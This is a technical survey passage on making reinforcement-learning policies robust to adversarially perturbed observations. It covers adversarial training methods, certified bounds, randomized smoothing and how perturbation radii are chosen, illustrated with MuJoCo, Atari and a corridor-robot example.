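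Suppose action a has a value of 9, with a range from 8 to 10. One alternative has a value of 8.5 and ranges up to 9.5, so its range overlaps with a's by 1.5 and the loss is 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.25), or about 0.9. A second alternative has a value of 5 and ranges up to 8.5. Its overlap is smaller, at 0.5, but its loss is 4 × (0.5 + 2) = 10. Training therefore puts much more weight on ruling out the worse action.

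For PPO, RADIAL computes the ordinary loss with worst-case action probabilities. It uses the lowest probability the ball allows for an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for one that turned out worse.

RADIAL computes its ranges with interval arithmetic, the form of relaxation that takes the least computation. A complete DQN training run took 17 hours with RADIAL and 35 with SA on the same hardware. Both policies were trained against changes of one grey level. When Oikarinen and colleagues attacked them with changes of three grey levels in Road Runner, the RADIAL policy scored 39,560 and the SA policy 20,170. With changes of five grey levels in Pong, the RADIAL policy still scored 21, while the SA policy scored −19.75.

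The improvement from robust training depends partly on which ordinary policy researchers use for comparison. A3C, a different training algorithm, produced a Pong policy that kept its perfect score against changes of three grey levels without robust training. The paper suggests that the policy's network layout and more random training may explain this.

The evidence for RADIAL on MuJoCo robots is weaker because the original tests used only the MAD attack, under which the walker earned a return of 4,475 at a radius of 0.075. In 2026, Andam and colleagues trained their own RADIAL walker and attacked it at the smaller radius of 0.05 with adversaries that had learned about the policy, and its return fell to 543.

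### Training against a learned adversary

Penalties on single actions do not steer a policy away from situations where one mistake would be disastrous. For example, a robot on a ledge may change its movements only slightly in response to perturbations and still fall off. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this problem using alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

The policy and the adversary are separate neural networks that take turns training. The adversary stays fixed while the policy collects episodes under attack and learns to increase its return, and then the policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to reduce it. The policy has to learn from the perturbed observations it received. Training it on the true states gave worse results, since it cannot observe those states under attack.

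ATLA is also a form of adversarial training, but its attacker is much stronger and adapts to the policy. Zhang and colleagues also gave some policies an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, because past observations can help reveal the true state. They trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The entries below show the natural return and the lowest return under hundreds of adversaries.

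| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

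PPO policies trained with an LSTM but no adversary did about as badly under attack as ordinary PPO policies. On Ant, ATLA was not enough without the SA penalty. ATLA combined with the penalty was the most robust method on all four robots, which suggests that the penalty and the adversary correct different faults.

ATLA's main drawback is that the adversary needs its own experience of the environment. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate that ATLA takes about twice the samples and computation of ordinary training. A policy may also overfit to the one adversary it trained against. They give the example of a walker trained with PA-ATLA, a later version of ATLA that uses the PA-AD attack. The walker learned to hop on one leg and earned a high return under attack, but they took the strange gait as a possible sign of overfitting.

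### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues wanted a policy to take future attacks into account without the expense of training an adversary. Their method, WocaR, starts from the set of actions that some observation in the ball could make the policy π choose:

$$A_{adv}(s)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{for some}\ \hat s\in B(s)\}$$

The worst-case value $\underline{Q}$ of an action then assumes that, from the next state on, the adversary always picks the most harmful action in this set:

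$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr]$$

In the corridor with ε = 0.6 m, the ordinary critic assigns a value of 9 to driving forward from 2 m, but the action's worst-case value is −9 because a false reading at 3 m can send the robot down the stairs.

WocaR trains a second critic to estimate these values from data the policy has already collected, and encourages actions that score well with both critics. The policy can learn to avoid the ledge even if it has never fallen off it under attack. WocaR also adds a smoothness penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most.

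Convex relaxation supplies the set of possible actions, which may include some that no observation could cause, so the estimated values can be too pessimistic. For continuous actions, the algorithm must also search the set for the worst one, using 50 steps of gradient descent. On the walker, Liang and colleagues report a worst-case return 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training samples and half the time.

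The second, worst-case critic is not enough by itself. When Andam and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy with it but without the SA smoothness penalty, the policy earned a return of 5,666 without an attack and −89 under attack. Adding the penalty raised the return under attack to 4,397.

### Limiting how fast the network can change

All of these methods train a standard network to be smooth. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead builds smoothness into the network itself. Its method, SortRL, gives each action a score that cannot change by more than the largest change in any single input. This property is called 1-Lipschitz continuity in the ℓ∞ norm.

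Each unit in the network adds trainable constants b to its inputs x, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

$$x_{new}=\sum_i(1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\,|x+b|_{(i)}$$

Here (i) marks the i-th largest entry, and ρ is a constant in [0, 1). None of these steps increases the largest difference between two inputs, and the weights sum to at most 1, so the limit holds for the whole network.

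Therefore, if the best action's score is at least 2ε above the next highest, no perturbation in the ball can put another action ahead, because each score can change by at most ε. The program can check this margin with a single run of the network, without searching the ball.

In the corridor, the robot must drive at 2 m and turn at 3 m. To be robust at both points, the policy must score driving at least 2ε above turning at 2 m and at least 2ε below it at 3 m, so driving's lead must change by at least 4ε. Each score can change by at most 1 over that metre, so the lead can change by at most 2. The policy can therefore be robust at both points only if ε is no more than 0.5 m, the same limit as for any policy that relies on the current reading alone. Since the policy has to switch actions somewhere, SortRL trains for a lead only at positions in its training data.

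A SortRL network is hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Its units' outputs are never negative and build up from layer to layer, and the averages needed to correct this keep shifting as the policy visits new states. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary policy as a teacher and record its actions in an environment without attacks. They then train the SortRL network to copy those actions, with an extra loss that widens the chosen action's lead over the alternatives wherever the network already agrees with the teacher. They report that the resulting policies were the most robust of those they compared on classic control tasks and video games, especially against large perturbations.

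The method works only for discrete actions and requires two rounds of training. The student also learns only from states the teacher visited, so a mistake may take it to a state for which it has no examples, and it cannot learn a safer route that the teacher never took.

### Weighing the possible true states

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that smoothness penalties fail once an attack changes the action, and that optimising for the worst case makes policies too cautious. They treat the true state as hidden and have the agent estimate the probability of each possible state from its observations. Their objective, adversarial counterfactual error, measures the value lost to the adversary under those beliefs, and training balances minimising it against maximising the ordinary return. The exact error is impractical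 to compute in large tasks, so they minimise a cumulative approximation that needs no model of the environment.

Beliefs can make a policy less cautious. For example, the corridor robot turns when it is probably, but not certainly, at the doorway. The method's weakness is that it depends on the estimated probabilities, which an adversary can try to make wrong. Belaire and colleagues report better results than existing methods on MuJoCo, Atari and a highway-driving simulator.

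### Tuning the penalty during training

Almost all of these methods have a weight that balances ordinary return against robustness, and researchers usually choose it by training many policies with different values. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam and colleagues adjust the weight automatically during training.

They first prove new bounds on the gap between a policy's natural and worst-case returns. The RADIAL bound consists of RADIAL's loss plus the SA penalty, and the WocaR bound has the same structure. This helps explain why adding the SA penalty to either method improves it. They also correct the constant in the original SA bound, raising it from 19,802 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99.

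Robustness then becomes a constraint. The policy π maximises its natural return J(π) while an upper bound C(π) on the gap stays below a chosen share of that return, for instance 20%. After each round of training, the program updates the penalty weight λ by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\nu\,[C(\pi)-\Delta]\bigr)$$

where Δ is the largest gap allowed and ν is a step size. The weight increases while the bound is above the limit and decreases once it is below. A variant based on WocaR instead requires that the worst-case return should not fall from one policy update to the next.

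The table gives the natural return and the lowest average return under the three families of learned attack. The radii are 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| SA penalty, automatic weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
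| RADIAL and SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RADIAL and SA penalty, automatic weight | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR critic | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR critic and SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| WocaR variant, automatic weight | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

A policy with an automatic weight had the highest worst-case return on each robot, but no single version was best on all of them. Training took between 2.5 and 3.2 hours, compared with 2.2 for the plain SA penalty. The scores are for the most robust policy found for each method, whereas the 2021 table reports medians, so the two tables are not directly comparable. Returns also varied widely between episodes. For example, the best walker's return of 4,644 has a standard deviation of 1,333.

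A policy can lose more of its return under attack than the chosen tolerance allows. With a tolerance of 20%, the hopper trained with the SA penalty and an automatic weight lost 53%. This can happen because the program estimates the constants in the bound from recent episodes and leaves out some terms to keep training stable. The strictest tolerance was also not always the safest. On HalfCheetah under the robust Sarsa attack, the automatic version of RADIAL earned a return of 888 with a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 with 20%.

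### Limiting the attack so that the task stays solvable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also trains on attacked observations, but varies the strength of the attack from state to state to address the original problem with this approach. A fixed radius can be harmless in open ground but make a narrow bridge impossible to cross.

The rule compares two returns from a given state: the best an agent could achieve without an attack, and the best it could achieve under the worst attack. An attack is acceptable if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn the lower return plus at least a share α of the difference. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the bound on lost return.) If the two returns are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, the adapted agent must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

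Computing these best returns exactly is infeasible for a large task, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the policy and a critic that predicts the return for different attack sizes. It uses a gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation, then tests 40 sizes to find the largest that meets the condition. It draws the actual size at random so that most attacks are smaller than that. The critics have to keep learning because the policy keeps reaching new states.

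The experiments started with a HalfCheetah policy that could already run and trained it for another 30 million steps. The program for choosing attack sizes used a maximum ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and allowed occasional attacks of up to 0.5. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one fixed radius did well at that radius but much worse at smaller or larger ones. Drawing the radius at random protected policies across a wider range of attack sizes, but the policy trained with α = 0.6 earned higher rewards at every attack size tested and with no attack.

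This evidence comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the main tests used the same type of gradient attack as the training. The comparison still suggests that the 2020 failures came partly from attacking too strongly, too early and in the wrong places.

### What robustness costs

In the 2021 experiments, natural return fell most on HalfCheetah, where the SA penalty lowered it from 7,117 to 3,632 but raised the return under attack from −660 to 3,028. If every episode had either no attack or the worst one, attacks would have to occur in at least 49% of episodes for the penalised policy to have the higher average return. For the policy trained with ATLA, memory and the penalty, the threshold is 15%. The better choice of policy therefore depends on how often the worst attack occurs, which the radius does not measure.

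A heavier penalty does not necessarily make a policy more robust. Zhang and colleagues increased the weight for the hopper until the policy's natural return fell to 1,436, and the policy still did worse under attack than their ATLA policies. As in the corridor, the penalty discourages even the sharp changes of action that the task requires.

Some of the lost return may not carry over to new situations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, by training on 200 levels and testing on new ones. In CoinRun, robust training lowered the natural score from 8.31 to 7.12 on the training levels, but the scores on new levels were nearly equal, at 6.65 for the ordinary policy and 6.66 for the robust one. In Jumper, robust training lowered the score from 8.69 to 6.59 on the training levels and from 4.22 to 3.85 on new ones.

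Policies can also become too cautious. In a small grid world, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent preparing for the worst possible changes in the environment's dynamics avoids the route to the goal and never earns the reward. With attacks limited to α = 0.3, the agent reaches the goal. Roughly, the agent chooses a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in natural return. That factor is 0.43 for α = 0.3 and 1.5 for α = 0.6, so a higher α makes the agent less likely to trade natural return for safety.

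The penalty improved natural return on a few tasks, raising it from 5,271 to 6,624 on Humanoid and, with DDPG, from 1,870 to 4,540 on the walker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps on hard-to-learn tasks with many inputs, but the size of the gain depends on how well the ordinary policy was tuned. Ordinary PPO reached only about 2,000 on Humanoid with published settings, and new learning rates raised this to about 5,000. The penalised policies did about equally well with either group of settings, so the penalty may help partly by making training less sensitive to them.

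## What can be guaranteed inside the ball

Unlike an attack, a certificate covers every perturbation in the set. Computing one is fairly easy for a single decision but much harder for the return of a whole episode, because one changed action can lead to states that the unperturbed run never visits.

### Passing a box through a network

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, with a separate range for each input. A program can carry these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for the value of each action, as in training with convex relaxation. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

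Suppose the corridor robot's network has one such unit, h, and estimates the values of its two actions from the position x as follows:

$$h=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad Q(\text{drive})=9-18h,\qquad Q(\text{turn})=-10+20h$$

These estimates are exact at 2 m and nearly exact at 3 m. The two values cross at 2.5 m, where the robot should switch from driving to turning. With a reading of 2.1 m, the robot drives. The table shows what the program can prove about that choice for two radii.

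| Radius | Possible positions | Range of h | Value of driving | Value of turning | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.8 to 2.4 m | 0 to 0.4 | 1.8 to 9 | −10 to −2 | Yes |
| 0.5 m | 1.6 to 2.6 m | 0 to 0.6 | −1.8 to 9 | −10 to 2 | No |

With a radius of 0.3 m, the lowest value of driving is above the highest value of turning, so the network selects driving at every position in the box. With a radius of 0.5 m, the ranges overlap, and the robot would turn at 2.6 m.

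The ranges can overlap even when the action cannot change. Suppose the unit's input runs from −1 to 2, so h runs from 0 to 2, and two actions are worth 5 + 2h and 4 + h. Their ranges, 5 to 9 and 4 to 6, overlap, but the first action is always better by at least 1.

Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both values depend on the same h, but linear bounds keep track of it. If a ReLU's input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, two parallel lines enclose its output:

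$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

In this example, the lower line is ⅔z, which is never below −0.67. The first action's lead, 1 + h, is therefore at least 0.33, which is enough to certify that action. The bound is still loose, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the true minimum lead is 1.

Once lines have replaced all the ReLUs, the lower bound on an action's value is a linear function of the input, a·s + c. Its minimum over an ℓp ball of radius ε around the reading ŝ has an exact formula:

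$$\min_{\|s-\hat s\|_p\le\varepsilon}\,(a\cdot s+c)\;=\;a\cdot\hat s+c-\varepsilon\|a\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

For the ℓ∞ ball, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, the same sum that gave the worst perturbation of a linear classifier. This formula is a large part of why researchers prefer norm balls for proofs. Like projection, it works just as well with a separate radius for each input.

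### Counting the actions that cannot change

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used such bounds to report an action certification rate, the share of a policy's actions during test episodes that no perturbation in the ball could change. The table gives this rate for the DQN policies they trained with the state-adversarial penalty, using either convex relaxation or gradient search. It also gives each policy's average score under a ten-step attack that can change each pixel by at most one grey level.

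| Game | Relaxation: score under attack | Relaxation: actions certified | Gradient search: score under attack | Gradient search: actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 100% | 21 | 0% |
| Freeway | 30 | 100% | 23.7 | 0% |
| Bank Heist | 1,232 | 98.4% | 1,006 | 0% |
| Road Runner | 44,732 | 47.5% | 20,402 | 0% |

The two Pong policies did equally well under attack, but only one has been proved robust. A certification rate of zero therefore means only that the bounds were too wide for a proof, not that the policy is weak. A policy with a high rate may still choose bad actions, because the rate only measures whether its actions stay the same inside the ball.

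If every action in an episode is certified, as in Pong, the return is certified too. This argument fails if even a few actions are uncertified. At Bank Heist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 uncertified ones. Even with only one alternative action at each, there would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible runs to check.

### Choosing the action with the best lower bound

The robot needs a rule for choosing an action when its preferred one fails the test, and a certification rate doesn't provide one. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses the bounds to choose the action. Its method, CARRL, is added to a trained DQN. At each step, CARRL computes a lower bound on every action's value over the ball around the reading and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

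Suppose the corridor robot can also call for help, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Its reading is 2.6 m and ε is 0.3 m, so the true distance could be anywhere from 2.3 m to 2.9 m. An ordinary DQN acts on the reading as given and chooses to turn, for an estimated value of 2. But turning could be worth as little as −4 and driving as little as −7.2, so CARRL chooses to call for help.

CARRL also limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the unknown true state. The limit is the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. Turning could be worth up to 8 and calling for help is worth 0, so the robot gives up at most 8 by calling for help.

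This limit relies on the network's values being correct, which Everett and colleagues assume. If the values could be off by up to α, the limit would grow by 2α. The values also describe what happens if later readings are accurate, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for a whole episode under attack.

In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, an attack with a radius of 0.075 lowered an ordinary DQN's average return from 200 to 105. CARRL brought it back to 200 with an assumed radius of 0.1. Each decision with CARRL took only 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 for the DQN alone, though this network was tiny.

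In a second task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent, and only its reading of that agent's position was uncertain. Small assumed radii reduced collisions and raised the average reward, but above about 0.2 m the reward fell sharply. With a radius of 2 m and perfect readings, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. One likely reason is that it moved into states far from its training data, where the network's value estimates were unreliable.

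A slower method based on linear programming gives tighter bounds, but it chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time for radii below 0.1 m.

For Pong, Everett and colleagues used an adversary that moved the image of the game ball down by up to seven pixels, rather than a norm ball over pixel values. The program could therefore run the network on every possible ball position and find the worst case exactly. This kind of exhaustive check works when the set contains only a few images, and it requires neither a norm nor a relaxation.

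### Adding noise to certify a whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and allow some actions to change along the way. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. The adversary has a total budget B for the episode, which it can spread over the steps as it likes:

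$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2+\|\delta_2\|_2^2+\dots+\|\delta_T\|_2^2}\;\le\;B$$

Here δₜ is the perturbation at step t. Take any outcome, such as winning the game, that the noisy policy achieves with probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under any adversary within the budget, the theorem guarantees that

$$P(\text{outcome under attack})\;\ge\;\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If p is 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 0.74 for B = σ and 0.36 for B = 2σ.

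A single decision in the corridor shows where the formula comes from. The robot is at 2 m and adds noise with σ = 0.3 m to its reading. The correct action is to drive, which it does if the noisy reading is below 2.5 m. This happens with probability Φ(0.5/0.3), or 95%. If an adversary first adds 0.3 m to the reading, the probability falls to Φ(0.2/0.3), or 75%, which is the value in the theorem. Kumar and colleagues use a one-step game of this form to prove that no better general bound exists.

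The noise also makes the robot in this example less reliable. Without it, the robot would drive correctly every time, even with the adversary's 0.3 m error. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed policy, so it doesn't apply if an engineer certifies a policy with noise and then deploys it without noise.

The proof for image classifiers compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the original image and one on the altered image. In an episode, however, the robot's first action reveals something about its first noise value, and the adversary can use this to choose the next perturbation. For example, it might raise the second reading after positive noise and lower it after negative noise. The noisy readings over both steps then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the proof no longer applies.

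Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that the worst case for any adaptive adversary is no worse than a simple case in which the adversary spends its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. This simple case again involves two Gaussians. It is the worst case over all games and policies with the same p, so attacking only the first observation need not be the best strategy in a real game.

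To bound the average return, the method applies the theorem to the probability of exceeding each possible return and combines the results. It estimates these probabilities from 10,000 episodes without an attack, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence.

The experiments covered CartPole, Freeway, a hill-climbing car and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended policy earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong to 21 points, the bound was too low to be useful because the theorem must also hold for games in which one perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas the rounds of Pong are nearly independent.

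A budget for the whole episode is also hard to compare with the usual ball. Changing every pixel by one grey level uses a budget of 0.33 for one Atari frame and 3.3 for 100 frames. To guarantee that a 95% chance of winning stays above 50% under the 100-frame change, the noise level σ would have to exceed 2, twice the difference between black and white, which is too much noise for any policy to play the game.

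### Certifying a limit at every step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, return to an adversary with a fixed ℓ2 radius ε at each step. One of their methods averages the network's action values over many noisy copies of an observation and takes the action with the highest average. If the two best averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are q₁ and q₂, no perturbation smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr)$$

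can change the action. Averages of 0.8 and 0.6 give a radius of 0.29σ. More noise increases the factor σ but also brings the averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the game.

For a deterministic game with a known start, these radii let a program search all the runs an adversary could cause. At each state, the program lists every action that a perturbation of size ε could trigger, follows each one, and records the lowest return as a lower bound. It avoids repeated work where it can, but the number of branches can still grow very quickly. In Freeway, the bound exactly matched the return under a gradient attack over a wide range of radii, so neither the bound nor the attack could be improved at those radii. In Pong, the search gave a useful bound only for small radii and little noise.

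Wu and colleagues also bound, without searching, the return of a policy that adds noise at each step. A perturbation of size ε at each of H steps has total size at most ε√H. If this total equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that the proof covers only adversaries that do not adapt. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound for adaptive adversaries when B = ε√H.

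The study compared nine training methods. RADIAL had the strongest certificates in Freeway, and the state-adversarial penalty with relaxation had the strongest in Pong. Some policies with the same return under attack had very different certificates.

### Lower bounds for cautious objectives

Mu and colleagues bound how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, measured by an f-divergence, and then find the lowest average return that a shift of that size allows. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve. They report higher guaranteed returns than earlier methods for ℓ2 budgets, and extend the approach to ℓ1 budgets and to attacks that replace some of the actions.

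Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, apply this method to an objective that penalises variable returns. For a return X, they bound

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta X}\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

with β below zero. A policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has an average return of 0.5, but with β = −0.6 its score is only 0.43. More negative values of β mean more caution.

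The setting is otherwise similar to that of Kumar and colleagues, with a policy that adds Gaussian noise and an adversary that has one budget for the whole episode. The program estimates the two unknowns from a small set of episodes and computes the bound from a larger set, with 99% confidence. The theory covers every ℓp norm except ℓ∞, which most experiments in the field use.

The experiments used Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task (noise of 0.05), CartPole (0.2), and a machine-maintenance problem (0.5). Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of caution and certified each under several values of β, including the ordinary average return. Cautious training generally raised the guaranteed return, especially for large budgets, but only up to a point. In Lunar Lander, the bound on the average return rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

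The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears from level 0 to level 9. A repair costs 2 before level 9 and 5 at level 9, and the best policy is to repair once wear reaches some threshold. Cautious policies repair earlier, so a reading that is slightly too low is less likely to let the machine reach level 9, but repairing too early wastes money.

For an ℓ1 budget ε, an attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. In Lunar Lander, where the budgets ran up to 1, this limit reaches 0.99 at a budget of 0.25. At larger budgets, almost any shift towards bad episodes is within the limit, so the bound mostly reflects the worst returns that occur without an attack. Cautious training raises those returns, which may explain much of its advantage at these budgets.

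The relaxation is provably tight only for ℓ2 budgets, and Li and colleagues ran no attacks to measure the gap between their bounds and actual returns. They also assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption for ℓ2, and therefore for ℓ1, because a perturbation's ℓ1 size is never smaller than its ℓ2 size. The proof does not cover ℓp norms with p > 2. With an ℓ4 budget, spreading a perturbation evenly over 100 steps makes its ℓ2 size 3.2 times as large as concentrating it in one step, so a bound based on the first step alone could be too high. The experiments used only ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets.

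### What a certificate tells an engineer

A certificate guarantees its conclusion only if the error stays in the set. The proof cannot show that it does, because the calculation uses the network, the reading and the radius but no information about the sensor. For the corridor robot with a reading of 2.1 m and a radius of 0.3 m, the program proved that the network selects driving at every position from 1.8 m to 2.4 m. If the reading arrived one step late and the robot is really at 3.1 m, driving on takes it down the stairs, even though the certificate is still mathematically correct.

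Choosing ε requires measurements of the sensor's error. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation of the error given in the sensor's data sheet. If the errors are Gaussian, this covers about 95% of readings, and the guarantee does not apply to the other 5%.

A whole-episode certificate sets one error budget for the entire run. A sensor mounted 5 cm off uses 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 m of that budget over 100 steps, although no single reading is wrong by more than 5 cm. The certificate also depends on the episodes used to estimate it, which usually come from a simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the guaranteed return may not hold even with a perfect sensor.

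## Choosing the radius and shape of the set

For simulated robots, researchers usually use a ball as the perturbation set and reuse the radius from earlier experiments so that they can compare results. Some newer work gives each coordinate its own radius. Researchers then have to decide whether each radius should reflect how much the coordinate varies, how sensitive the policy is to it, or how inaccurate its sensor is.

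### The standard radii

The table gives the usual ℓ∞ radii, which Zhang and colleagues used for DDPG policies in their 2020 experiments, and the policies' average returns. The last column shows the more robust of two policies trained with the state-adversarial penalty. In InvertedPendulum, the policy balances a pole on a cart. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a jointed arm to a target, and returns closer to zero are better.

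| Task | Radius | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, random noise | Ordinary policy, strongest attack | Penalised policy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 790 | 1,986 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 606 | 1,609 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 142 | 2,007 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −27.9 | −12.1 |

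The same paper used 0.075 for Humanoid and 1/255 for Atari games.

In the first four tasks, random noise lowered the ordinary policy's return by at most 7%, while the strongest attack lowered it by 58% to 91%. These radii are convenient for a benchmark because they reveal large differences between attacks and between training methods, but they do not show how wrong a real reading is likely to be.

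Sensor error partly motivates this research. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cited "unpredictable sensing noise" in 2021 as a reason to study perturbed observations. But they listed the radii in their 2020 experiments without linking them to any instrument, and a simulated hopper has no physical sensor with a published accuracy. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) write in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* that radii in earlier work were often selected empirically. Everett and colleagues suggested setting the radius to twice the standard deviation given in the sensor's data sheet, but this requires a real sensor.

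The Atari radius of one grey level has a clearer physical meaning, but the file format sets the size of a grey level. A camera in poor light can easily produce noise of several grey levels.

In 2026, Andam and colleagues kept the usual radii so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones. Researchers who change a radius have to attack all the older policies again. Some studies depart from this convention. Later comparisons of PPO policies used 0.15 for Ant instead of 0.2, and Chen and colleagues tested three robots at the same four radii, from 0.05 to 0.20.

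### The physical size of a normalised ball

The MuJoCo radii are in standard deviations, so in physical units the ball is already a box with unequal sides. It allows an error of up to εσᵢ in a coordinate whose standard deviation is σᵢ. At the hopper's radius of 0.075, a height with a standard deviation of 0.1 m can be wrong by up to 7.5 mm, and a speed with a standard deviation of 2 m/s by up to 0.15 m/s.

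Those sides depend on how the robot moved while the program collected its statistics, which usually has little to do with the accuracy of its sensors. Suppose the height sensor can be wrong by 10 mm and the speed sensor by 0.05 m/s:

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Largest error in the ball, ε = 0.075 | Largest sensor error | Radius that matches the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.1 m | 7.5 mm | 10 mm | 0.1 |
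| Speed | 2 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.025 |

The ball is too small for the height sensor and three times too large for the speed sensor. Increasing ε to 0.1 would cover every height error, but it would also allow speed errors four times as large as the sensor can make. A policy trained on that ball could become needlessly cautious about its speed.

A robot that holds its torso at a nearly constant height has a small standard deviation for height, so the ball allows only tiny height errors, even though holding steady does not make the height sensor more accurate.

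The scale also depends on which policy supplied the data. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues computed the standard deviations from runs of the ordinary policy without an adversary, which gives all policies for the same robot a common scale. If each policy uses statistics from its own training, the same ε can allow different physical errors. At ε = 0.075, a policy whose speed had a standard deviation of 2 m/s would face speed errors of up to 0.15 m/s, while one with a standard deviation of 1 m/s would face errors of up to half that. The second policy could look more robust only because it was tested with smaller errors.

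At Reacher's radius of 1.5, the allowed range is three standard deviations wide. If a coordinate is normally distributed and its true value is at the mean, this range contains 87% of the coordinate's usual values. A reading from a range this wide gives the policy little information about that coordinate.

### Radii in the original units

Researchers can also set the radius before normalisation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studies controllers trained to respect safety limits, applies one radius to every coordinate in its original units, so different tasks need different radii. The radii are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for three simulated car and drone tasks, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for a fourth task called DroneCircle, and from 0.003 to 0.007 for the driving simulator MetaDrive.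 The DroneCircle values cover the range over which the measured safety cost rose with the radius, so they too reflect the effect of the attack and not the accuracy of a sensor.

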